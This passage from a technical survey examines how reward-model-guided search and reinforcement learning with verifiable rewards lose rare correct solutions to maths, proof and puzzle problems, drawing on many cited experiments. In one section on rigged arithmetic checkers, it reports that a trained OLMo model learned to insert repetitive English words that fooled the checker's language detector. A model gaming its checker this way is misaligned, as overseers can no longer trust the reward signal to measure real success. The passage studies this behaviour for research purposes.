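If scores lie between 0 and 1, the temperature of 10 in the last column makes the best candidate at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst. Surprisingly, this nearly random choice kept a valid path more often than the verifier's ranking did. The scores may still be useful. The top eight candidates may resemble one another and share the same mistake, while eight random picks are more varied, and the measure requires only one valid survivor. Yu and colleagues did not report whether searches with stochastic selection solved more problems. A nearly random search would also explore many bad paths, so it could lose the advantage that guidance gives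 when only a few solutions are finished.

The other remedy completes each candidate once before judging it. The search ranks candidates by λr + (1 − λ)v, where r is the verifier's score for the finished solution and v is its score for the partial one. Ignoring the partial score (λ = 1) worked best, with gains of 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 and 2.5 on the two unfamiliar levels. Weighting the two scores equally lowered accuracy on MATH by 0.8 points. The same verifier supplies both scores, so the gain must come from scoring a finished solution. But the method requires generating a full solution for each candidate at every step, and a single completion is a poor test of a rare approach. If the generator completes an approach correctly 5% of the time, one attempt will make it look bad in 19 cases out of 20.

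The generators date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current models. Yu and colleagues did not test larger scorers or more training data. They also found that the public step labels were noisy and sometimes missing, which may explain the process scorer's poor results. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how large the loss would be today. Coverage matters most when a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out the correct solution at the end. A system that must return one answer without such a check may show a different pattern.

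### When the system returns one answer

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) makes that comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the process reward model built for it. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy when it ranked solutions by the score of their last step. The better of two beam searches averaged 71.9%. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which completes a solution from each new point in the tree and uses its final score to decide where to explore next, averaged 71.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the searches generated many more tokens.

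At least one of eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of the problems, so best-of-8 missed an available correct answer on about 7% of them. Search did not recover that loss. Considering more candidate steps did not help either. A search that followed only the best next step scored 71.6% when it chose from 6 candidates and 71.2% when it chose from 20.

Cinquin and colleagues blame the scores of early steps. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on types of problem outside the scorer's training data. Some of the decline at earlier steps is unavoidable, because even a perfect scorer cannot predict whether a sound opening will be followed by an arithmetic slip. Beam search uses these less informative early scores to discard partial solutions permanently,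 whereas best-of-N chooses only among complete solutions.

Search sometimes beats best-of-N on single answers, but neither method is better in general. In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), beam search solved 73% of MATH-500 with the generator Qwen2.5-3B, while best-of-N with a process reward model solved 61%. With Llama3.1-8B, beam search solved 56% and best-of-N solved 62%.

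Li and colleagues also varied how diverse the candidates were. Sampling at a higher temperature lowered the accuracy of best-of-N, even though coverage stayed stable until the temperature exceeded 0.9. The candidates still included correct answers, but the reward model chose them less often. Monte Carlo tree search did best with a shallow tree and a moderate five branches at each point. Making the generator's outputs more varied can therefore lower accuracy if the scorer stays the same.

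Their explanation is that reward models overrate rare wrong answers. On most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times in the sample. This conflicts with the preference for familiar text found in audits, but resembles the case in the theory section where unusual outputs have noisier scores. However, the evidence lacks a baseline. If 20 wrong solutions to a question give 15 different answers, most of those answers are rare, and a scorer that ignored frequency would often rank a rare one highest.

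Li and colleagues' remedy is to add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer. Together with changes to how the system generates new solutions, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 76% for the Qwen model and 67% for the Llama model. Pooling these scores helps a solution that reaches a common answer by an unusual method, but it puts a correct answer that only one solution reaches at a disadvantage. For example, a correct answer with a single score of 0.9 would lose to a wrong answer that four solutions reach with scores of 0.3 each, for a total of 1.2.

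Another of their results favours the scorer. They sorted questions by how often the generator solved them in ten attempts. Best-of-32 with a reward model did worse than a simple majority vote on the easiest questions, but better on the hardest, which the generator had solved once or not at all. A majority vote almost always discards an answer that appears once in ten attempts, so on the hardest questions the reward model kept correct answers that the vote would have discarded.

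### Fewer and gentler cuts

The clearest success for guided search comes from models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained an outcome value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning traces. They tested it on 120 problems from four high-school mathematics competitions, with a small DeepSeek reasoning model as the generator and a budget of 256 solutions per problem:

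| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Majority vote weighted by the scorer | 43.2% |
| Guided search, then weighted vote | 45.7% |

Search therefore raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or about three problems, over using the scorer only to weight finished solutions. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues replaced the scorer's choices during the search with random ones but kept the weighted vote, so the scorer's guidance helped.

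The design prunes much less than Yu and colleagues' search did. It scores blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the average response was about 11,200 tokens long, so a typical solution goes through about three rounds of selection. Each round keeps half of the candidates, whereas Yu and colleagues kept one in eight over as many as 30 steps. With larger budgets, the design also runs several separate searches in parallel, so a bad choice in one cannot remove a path from another. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy, which is consistent with losses compounding over rounds. The scorer had also trained on traces like those it scored. Search added less than half a point with two older process reward models that had not trained on such traces.

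The advantage was smaller for larger generators. Search beat the majority vote by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On one of the four competitions, AIME 2025, the larger model scored 59.6% with search and 67.0% with the vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning was too unlike the scorer's training data, which consisted of completions by the smallest model. The larger models also had smaller budgets, which may explain part of the smaller advantage. The experiment compares single answers, so it doesn't show whether guided search or independent attempts would find more correct solutions overall.

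### Resampling paths in proportion to their scores

A beam search that keeps eight paths always discards the ninth-best. *Particle filtering*, also called sequential Monte Carlo, replaces this cut-off with weighted random sampling. The system extends N partial solutions (the "particles") by one step, gives each a weight based on its score, and draws N survivors with replacement. A path with a high weight may be copied several times, but one with a low weight can still survive.

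Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse how closely this procedure approaches an ideal target: the generator's own distribution restricted to correct solutions. In that target every correct type keeps its share, so its survival ratio is 1. For a solution of H steps, they prove that the distance between the procedure's output and the target is at most

H · √(C(D + 1)/N).

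Here D measures the scorer's error, and C is the largest factor by which a single step can raise the chance of success. The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs.

Rare but decisive steps make C large. If an unusual idea raises the chance of success from 2% to 60%, C is at least 30, and the same guarantee requires six times as many particles as with C = 5. The guarantee is also weak for rare types, since even a distance of 0.01 would allow a type that makes up 1% of correct solutions to disappear. The bound is also loose. With 30 steps, C = 5 and a perfect scorer, it requires 450,000 particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

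With 32 particles, Golowich and colleagues got higher accuracy than best-of-32 on most MATH-500 problems. But the scorer's accuracy, as the theory measures it, did not predict the accuracy of the answers. Larger scoring errors often went with better results, and they leave this as an open question.

Zhu and Lu (2026) show in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* when particle filtering can work efficiently with an imperfect scorer. If the scores for successive steps are consistent with one another to within an error of about 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the computation needed grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially. The tolerable error therefore shrinks as solutions get longer.

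Random resampling can also lose a partial solution that the scorer rated correctly. Suppose 16 partial solutions always have equal scores, and the algorithm draws each survivor independently, as in Golowich and colleagues' version. Any two survivors have a 1/16 chance of descending from the same parent in each round. After 30 rounds, the chance that they come from different first steps is only (15/16)³⁰, or 14%, so most of the variety is gone. *Systematic resampling*, which uses evenly spaced draws, avoids this loss because it copies each of the 16 equally scored partial solutions exactly once.

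Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) use systematic resampling in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* and address a different problem. They found that a process reward model scored partial solutions higher than their chance of success justified, and that a few paths soon held most of the weight. To detect this concentration, they compute the effective number of particles, 1/Σw², from the weights w. If one of eight paths holds 65% of the weight and the others hold 5% each, the effective number is 2.3.

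When this number falls below half of N, their method flattens the weights, most strongly in the early steps. In the example, the leading path's weight would fall from 65% to about 23% at the start of a solution, and the others would each rise to 11%. A variant also generates one further step from every path and uses that step's score to adjust the weights. Golowich and colleagues give a theoretical reason for looking ahead: any method that doesn't do so needs more particles as solutions get longer, even if its scorer is always roughly right.

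With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, flattening raised average accuracy on AIME 2025 from 19.8% to 25.1%, while best-of-N reached 15.8% and beam search 16.2%. On AIME 2024 it made almost no difference (21.0% against 21.6%). Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gain on AIME 2025 is between one and two problems. Giannone and colleagues write that the advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows, but in these tests the gains were larger when the averages gave more weight to large budgets.

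Giannone and colleagues also found that ordinary particle filtering settled on fairly short solutions, while the flattened version produced both short and much longer ones. This is some evidence that early pruning removes a particular type of solution, though length is only a crude way to tell methods apart. They acknowledge that flattening corrects overconfidence but cannot fix a consistently wrong score. If a scorer always rates a method low, flatter weights only keep solutions that use it in the search for longer.

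### Scorers that estimate their own uncertainty

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each score is. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, score each step repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the scorer's network, and measure how much the scores vary. In one search on MATH, a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 and a correct step scored 0.76. But the variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, so the higher score was much less reliable.

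A rule that penalised uncertainty would have chosen correctly in this case, but it would also discard a correct step by an unfamiliar method, which would probably have a high variance too. Song and colleagues instead evaluate promising but uncertain candidates again, and they report higher accuracy than with other search methods on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

They also prove that if the search follows single scores, mistakes on unfamiliar steps accumulate in proportion to the length of the solution, but they accumulate more slowly if the search averages a growing number of scores. The proof assumes that the scorer's errors average out to zero. It also includes a bonus for uncertainty, but the bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The benefit comes from averaging, which reduces random errors. If the scorer consistently underrates an unusual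 method, the average will still be too low.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, applied the idea to their own earlier search. With 16 finished solutions, coverage rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, and selection failures fell most where valid paths were scarce. Plain repeated sampling reached 90.8%, so the new method almost eliminated the harm from pruning at that sample size but produced no net gain. With one finished solution, it did worse than ordinary guided search. It was also ineffective on MATH.

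*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports a clearer failure. Its method trains a separate model to predict when the scorer is unreliable, and generates more candidates at those points. The predictions were good on held-out data similar to the training data. In searches, though, the method only matched beam search on ordinary instruction-following models, and on reasoning models its results got worse as the computing budget grew. The proposed explanation is that both the scorer and the model that predicts its errors become unreliable because search leads to partial solutions unlike those in the training data.

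### Pruning only what cannot succeed

All these methods discard partial solutions based on an estimate, but for some problems a program can prove that a partial solution is a dead end. In graph colouring, for instance, neighbouring points must have different colours, so once two neighbours are both red, no later choice can make the solution valid. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that identifies which earlier decisions caused such a conflict. The search then returns to the latest of those decisions and records the conflict to avoid repeating it.

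They prove that this search never prunes a valid solution if the verifier makes no mistakes, and that it will eventually find one if the possibilities are finite, the generator proposes every option and the search has no time limit. On 2,000 colouring problems, it needed 35% to 40% fewer calls to the verifier than a search that always revised its most recent step. Across five reasoning tasks, its success rate averaged 75.9% and 84.2% with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 72.5% and 81.8% for Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method.

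Most mathematical reasoning in ordinary language has no verifier of this kind, because a strange opening can rarely be proved hopeless. The generator must also propose every option, which is hard to achieve for rare solutions. If a model suggests a particular step once in 1,000 attempts and the search asks for eight suggestions, the step will be missing more than 99% of the time, even if a verifier would have accepted it.

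## Training experiments: what happens to alternative correct solutions

Search leaves the generator unchanged, but training on the scores can make it almost stop writing some correct solutions.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) first measured this kind of loss in RLHF, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the study found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. Some later papers, including *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), repeat only the first finding. Summaries have no answer key, so a fall in variety does not show whether the lost summaries were good.

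### Much of the loss comes before any scorer

Chat models usually go through several stages of training, so comparing the finished model with the original doesn't show what each stage did. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. On 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity. In the second stage, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

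| Version | Imitating example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses came from imitation, a stage in which no scorer ranks the model's outputs. The Think model may have lost so much because its examples came from only two other models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning, so selection could have narrowed the examples before Olmo was trained on them.

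The 93% for RL-Zero may be high because this training did not select very hard. On the GSM8K word problems, the RL-Zero models answered 49% to 61% correctly on the first attempt, about the same as the original model's 56%, while the Think model answered 93% correctly. Averages over tasks also hide large losses on individual tasks. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the original diversity from the Instruct model.

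Some of the lost variety was mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, only 38% remained, so most of the apparent loss there came from removing wrong programs. Embedding distance is a rough measure, and they applied it to final answers without the reasoning behind them, so two different methods that lead to the same short answer would look identical.

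### Rare proofs and a faultless checker

Testing whether selection itself loses correct outputs requires a scorer that makes no errors. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used the proof checker Lean. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes formal proofs, with GRPO on 9,600 theorems. The model made 32 attempts at each theorem, and the attempts that passed Lean's check earned a reward.

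On 200 theorems held back from training, the trained model did much better than the original with 1 to 16 attempts. Its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and at the highest numbers of attempts, up to 512, the original solved more theorems.

To find out why, He and colleagues took the attempts at the first 800 training problems and ranked each problem's 32 attempts by their probability under the original model. They then computed an *uplift rate* for each rank j:

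u_j = the share of correct proofs at rank j whose probability was higher after training than before.

Training often raised the probability of correct proofs that were already the most probable, and did so steadily less often for proofs ranked lower. It almost never raised the probability of the least probable correct proofs, although Lean had accepted them. He et al. call this *rank bias*.

A proof can rank low just because it is long or uses odd variable names, so the experiment shows that training neglects improbable texts, but not that it neglects unusual methods.

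A little arithmetic shows why neglected proofs matter mostly in large samples. GRPO limits how far one update can move a response's probability. Suppose training raises the chance of a correct proof by 20%:

| Original chance per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| 1 in 512 | 0.20% → 0.23% | 63% → 70% |

Pass@512 can improve only on theorems that the model rarely proves, whose proofs have low probabilities. If training left those probabilities unchanged, pass@512 would stay the same. It can fall because probabilities add up to 1, so making common outputs more likely makes others less likely.

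The GRPO formula doesn't itself favour common proofs, since it gives every correct proof in a group the same advantage. He et al. suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser, which turns the formula into changes to the model's weights. They found the same bias in a toy problem in which a small network chose among 128 actions.

### Paying more for unlikely proofs

Their remedy, the *unlikeliness reward*, pays less for correct proofs that the model already finds probable:

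r_i = R_i · (1 − β (G − rank_i)/G).

R_i is 1 if Lean accepts proof i and 0 otherwise, G is the number of attempts, and a low rank means a high probability. With β = 0.25, a correct proof gets a reward of about 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and about 1 if it is the least probable. An incorrect proof gets 0 regardless of its probability.

In the geometry problem from the first section, nine of 16 answers were correct, and the ordinary reward gave each correct answer an advantage of +0.88. If the eight coordinate solutions are the most probable answers and the reflection solution is the least probable, the new reward gives the reflection solution an advantage of +1.26 and the most probable coordinate solution +0.70. The new reward therefore reinforces the reflection solution more strongly each time it appears, though coordinate solutions still appear eight times as often.

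He and colleagues counted how many of the 9,600 training theorems each model solved in 32 attempts during a single pass. No model had seen a theorem before attempting it, so memorisation cannot explain the results.

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Stronger KL penalty, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Stronger KL penalty, unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
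| Stronger KL penalty, unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The best version more than doubled the gain from training, from 153 theorems to 358. But most of the improvement over standard GRPO is possible without the unlikeliness reward (third row). The first update on a batch moves the common proofs to GRPO's limit, so a second update mainly affects the rare ones. Extra updates take longer, and too many made training unstable. A stronger KL penalty on its own stopped the decline at large sample sizes but gave little improvement over the original model.

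The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The best version reversed the bias, making training more likely to reinforce improbable proofs than probable ones. A model from a larger training run with this method solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems in 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original model.

### How one correct solution takes over

Training can lose a correct solution even without rank bias. Suppose a task has two correct solutions and the checker gives both the same reward. The model writes the first more often, so more of the rewarded samples contain it, and training raises its probability more. The next batch contains more copies of the first solution and fewer of the second. Eventually whole batches contain no example of the second solution, so training can no longer reinforce it.

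The theory section's opening example gives a sense of the size of this effect. Its generator writes a common correct type 30% of the time, a rare correct type 3% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Let the model have one adjustable number for each of the three, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers, and train it with a perfect checker and no KL penalty. The average update raises the number for a correct type at a rate proportional to

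p(1 − J),

where p is the type's current probability and J is the model's accuracy. The common type's number therefore rises ten times as fast at first. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the odds of the common type against the rare one have grown from 10 to 1 to about 128 to 1. The rare type has fallen from 3% of outputs to 0.8%. At the start, 39% of groups of 16 samples contain it, and at the end only 12% do.

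The KL-regularised optimum would have kept the odds at 10 to 1. The difference comes from the path training takes, since both types earn the same reward throughout. A real language model shares its weights among all outputs, so the exact figures do not apply to it.

d'Aliberti and colleagues prove a version of this winner-takes-all result for an idealised model and tested it with their benchmark, ModeBench. Its five kinds of task all have several correct solutions, such as different ways to colour a graph. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of task with three RLVR algorithms, five times each, and measured how often two correct answers to a prompt used different solutions. This diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. In the Python task, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for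 as few as 22.

Much stronger models also concentrate on few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered 128 of the benchmark's Level-3 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but two answers to the same problem gave the same colouring 95.1% of the time. Even 512 attempts at each Python problem found only between one and four different correct answers, although these problems had several hundred on average.

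These tests cover only the finished model, so they do not show that RLVR caused the concentration. A harmless habit, such as trying the colours in the order the prompt lists them, could produce much of it. The concentration doesn't hurt someone who needs just one valid colouring, but it matters if the usual colouring later becomes unavailable.

### Practising solutions that have become rare

Because a vanished solution gets no reinforcement, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of every correct solution that the model finds to a training prompt. They then train the model on the stored examples as well as on new samples, adding the loss

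L = −(1/|B|) Σ_c log π(e_c|x)/|e_c|.

B is the set of stored solutions to prompt x, e_c is the example of solution c, |e_c| is its length in tokens, and π is the model's probability. Every solution has equal weight, however often the model found it.

In one set of tests with a small Qwen model, combining this *replay* method with an algorithm called MaxRL gave a pass@8 score 90% higher than training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and 1.9 times as many effective solutions per prompt. That comparison changed both the algorithm and the use of replay. When Dr. GRPO was used both with and without replay, replay raised the effective number of solutions on harder graph-colouring problems from 1.04 to 1.55. The stored examples came from training prompts, so the models could not just reproduce them in the test.

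Weighting solutions equally contributed to the variety. When the model instead practised solutions in proportion to how often it had found them, it produced about 0.6 fewer colourings per prompt. To test whether the extra solutions were useful, the researchers took eight answers to a problem, removed an option such as a colour or an ingredient from the task, and checked the answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left.

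Replay cannot preserve a solution that the model never finds, and it needs a program that can distinguish between solutions. A strong KL penalty also preserved variety, but it usually lowered accuracy. The penalty did better than replay on two of the tasks, where the original model's outputs were already varied.

Too little variety may also harm accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five versions of RLVR. In each case, accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose and then fell abruptly. They counted two solutions as the same strategy if training on either one changed the probabilities of other solutions in much the same way. On MATH-500, strategies defined this way roughly matched methods that a person would recognise. The model concentrated on one strategy before its accuracy fell, and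 a penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent the fall.

Huang and colleagues prove that such a penalty fails if one strategy earns enough more reward than the next best. This is consistent with the result that equally rewarded solutions keep their proportions, because a strategy that succeeds more often earns a higher average reward. To prevent this failure, they give the model hints about different methods during training and stop any one strategy from growing much faster than the others, which raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points. The hints came from another language model and could have helped in other ways, so the gain does not establish that lost variety caused the earlier collapse.

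### A checker that rejects English

The experiments described so far used accurate checkers. Egashira and colleagues instead used their rigged arithmetic checkers to train a small Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

Random false negatives only slowed learning, even when the checker rejected half of the correct answers. The checker that rejected a common way of typesetting formulas also only slowed learning. The models first stopped using that format, then learned to do the sums, and ended up about as accurate as models trained with an accurate checker.

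The most extreme checker rejected correct answers in English. At first these were almost all of the correct answers, but the rejection rate fell quickly and accuracy eventually recovered. The Qwen model had learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model had learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the detector.

Qwen had usually answered in English but switched to Chinese, and the final accuracy would not reveal the change. A checker that rejected an unusual type of correct answer would be even harder to notice. If that type made up 1% of correct answers, losing it would hardly delay training.

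The Chinese answers also show that training can make a rare output common. They became common because the checker rejected the usual alternative. In the theorem-proving experiment, by contrast, common proofs received the same reward as rare ones.

Accuracy recovers only if the model can find a correct answer that the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject area, the model gets no useful signal there. The same would be true of a single problem if the checker rejected its only solution. Their experiments used simple arithmetic, where a model can change the format or language of an answer without changing the calculation. If a checker rejects the method itself, the model may have no other method to use.

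### Newly solved problems can hide behind a falling pass@k

Several researchers have taken falling pass@k at large k as evidence that RLVR does not teach a model to do anything new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that pass@k combines gains on some problems with losses on others. A model could learn to solve 20 new problems while losing the ability to solve 30 others, and the total would show only a fall of 10.

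One experiment tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable during RLVR, mostly in the early stages, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable as training went on. Chance explains some of these changes. A problem with no successes in the first 256 attempts and one in the next 256 is weak evidence of learning, because a single success would be equally likely to fall in either half if the model hadn't changed. If there were five successes, all five would fall in the second half by chance only about 3% of the time.

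Chen and colleagues explain the losses by what they call *overtraining*. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 256 at p = 0 but about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Their training makes eight attempts at each problem. They argue that once one attempt succeeds, pass@256 is close to 100%, so training on that problem cannot make it more solvable and only concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

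One success in eight attempts proves less than the argument requires. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%. A model that solves it 0.2% of the time could also succeed once in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 40%. Further training on such problems could help.

The experiments still support the broader point. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

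The model can learn from eight failures because their version of RLVR gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of 0. Training therefore lowers the probability of the wrong answers, and some of that probability can move to correct ones that the model has not yet tried. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which training that only penalised wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while training that only rewarded correct answers reduced diversity.

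The method that Chen and colleagues propose gives most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. It also reduces the reward for correct answers. The table shows pass@256:

| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary RLVR (REINFORCE) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
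| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new method mostly avoids the losses, but stopping training after five passes also recovered much of the loss. The method's only large gain over the original model is on AIME 2025, where it amounts to three problems out of 30. Its first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on MATH-500 is lower than GRPO's, at 75.6% against 77.5%. All the figures come from one run of each method on one 7-billion-parameter model.

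Because pass@256 ignores which correct solution the model writes, none of these figures show whether alternative solutions survived.

### Does the model forget how to finish a solution?

A model may stop using a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer complete it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, write the chance of solving a problem by a given route as

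P(start the route) × P(finish | started).

They used Countdown, a puzzle in which three or four given numbers must be combined with arithmetic to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one solution is 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and another is 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model never wrote. They defined a solution's route as its first number and first operation, so both solutions belong to the route "4 ×". They examined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at different stages of RLVR.

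Training first widened the range of usable solutions the model found, then narrowed it. At step 50, the model found on average 33.7% of all solutions to a problem in 320 attempts. By step 275, first-attempt accuracy had risen from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of solutions found had fallen to 11.1%. The untrained model found only 9.7%, largely because it seldom wrote answers in a valid format.

On 58 problems that the model solved at both stages, the share of solutions found dropped from 56.4% to 28.6%, so the fall was not limited to problems that it had stopped solving.

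Zhou and Li then gave the later model the start of a route, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it finish. The model completed the chosen route in 21.2% of attempts with this help and 1.8% without it. For 28 routes that it had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275, supplying the start led to a correct finish 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50. The model had largely kept the ability to finish these routes but no longer started them on its own.

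This suggests that a user could recover lost solutions by asking for them, but the prompts that worked named a specific first step, so the user would already need to know part of the solution. Just telling the later model to use a different method raised the share of solutions found by only 1.4 percentage points. Sampling at a higher temperature raised it by 1.6 points, with some loss of accuracy.

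Zhou and Li got better results by blending part of the network at step 275 with the same part at step 50. This raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Taking half of the samples from each version raised the share to 21.1%, but accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.1%. Developers who keep earlier versions of a model can therefore recover some of the solutions that later training suppressed.

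No problem that the model failed at step 50 became solvable by step 275. Different starting points may explain why this result seems to contradict the overtraining study. Chen and colleagues compared later models with the untrained one and found that most gains came early. Zhou and Li started counting after the model had learned the answer format, when many early gains had already happened. In both experiments, the model stopped solving more problems than it started solving as training continued. Even with 2,048 attempts per problem, the Countdown model still failed 33 of the puzzles it had stopped solving.

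Longer problems leave more room for mistakes after the first step. On GSM8K and MATH-500, Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that the models had used before training but no longer used. The models reached a correct answer in 85% of attempts on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500, so most of these routes remained usable on longer problems too.

One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given how many he has now. The original Qwen model worked backwards from the present number in 10 of 64 attempts, all correct. After RLVR, the model never did so in 64 attempts and nearly always set up an equation. Both methods give 50 cookies, and the checker would have accepted either.

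### Training that keeps or adds variety

Olmo 3 behaved differently on the same problem. It worked backwards once in 64 attempts after imitation, eight times after DPO and six times after RLVR. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of its first calculation barely changed between imitation and RLVR, from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common openings to 3.1, while its pass@1 rose from 45% to 61%. For the Qwen model that went straight to RLVR, the entropy fell from the equivalent of 2.9 openings to 2.1.

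This is consistent with the large early loss that Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3, because Zhou and Li did not include the model from before the imitation stage. Both studies found that RLVR did little further harm to Olmo 3's variety. They seem to disagree about models that go straight to reinforcement learning, since the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity. But those models gained little accuracy on GSM8K, while the Qwen model's pass@1 over the six benchmarks rose from 38% to 51%, so its training probably selected more strongly among outputs.

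Imitation doesn't have to narrow the range of solutions a model finds if the training examples are varied. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on Countdown examples that showed several solutions to each puzzle. The model then found 70.9% of the solutions to new puzzles, compared with 26.8% for a model trained with GRPO. Its first-attempt accuracy was lower, at 33.3% compared with 42.9%.

Fine-tuning can even leave a model too varied. If 90% of people give one answer to a survey question and 10% another, two random people agree 82% of the time. A model that has only partly learned this pattern might split its answers 70 to 30, and two of its answers would then agree 58% of the time. It gives the minority answer three times too often. Skobelev and colleagues show that the difference between a model's rate of agreement and the true one depends on three terms:

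variance + squared bias + 2 p·b.

The variance measures how much the result changes from one training run to another. The vector p contains the true probabilities, and b is the model's average error in each. The first two terms always push towards too little variety. The third is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. In the example, the variance is zero, the squared bias is 0.08 and the third term is −0.32, so the difference is −0.24.

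Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages and found that their outputs varied too much in some cases and too little in others. They also fine-tuned four language models on answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four repeated themselves too much. Their answers agreed with each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those of the people surveyed. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. The researchers prove that the gap in agreement cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, so a model that learns the distribution accurately must also learn its variety. This guarantee applies to models trained to imitate a representative sample. It does not extend to training with a scorer that rewards every correct answer equally, because such a scorer does not specify how often each answer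 should appear.

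## Tests of refusal and abstention before and after selection

The solutions that disappeared in the training experiments were all answers rather than abstentions. Training can also make a model stop declining to answer. Abstentions are harder to score than answers because "I don't know" can be correct for one question and wrong for another.

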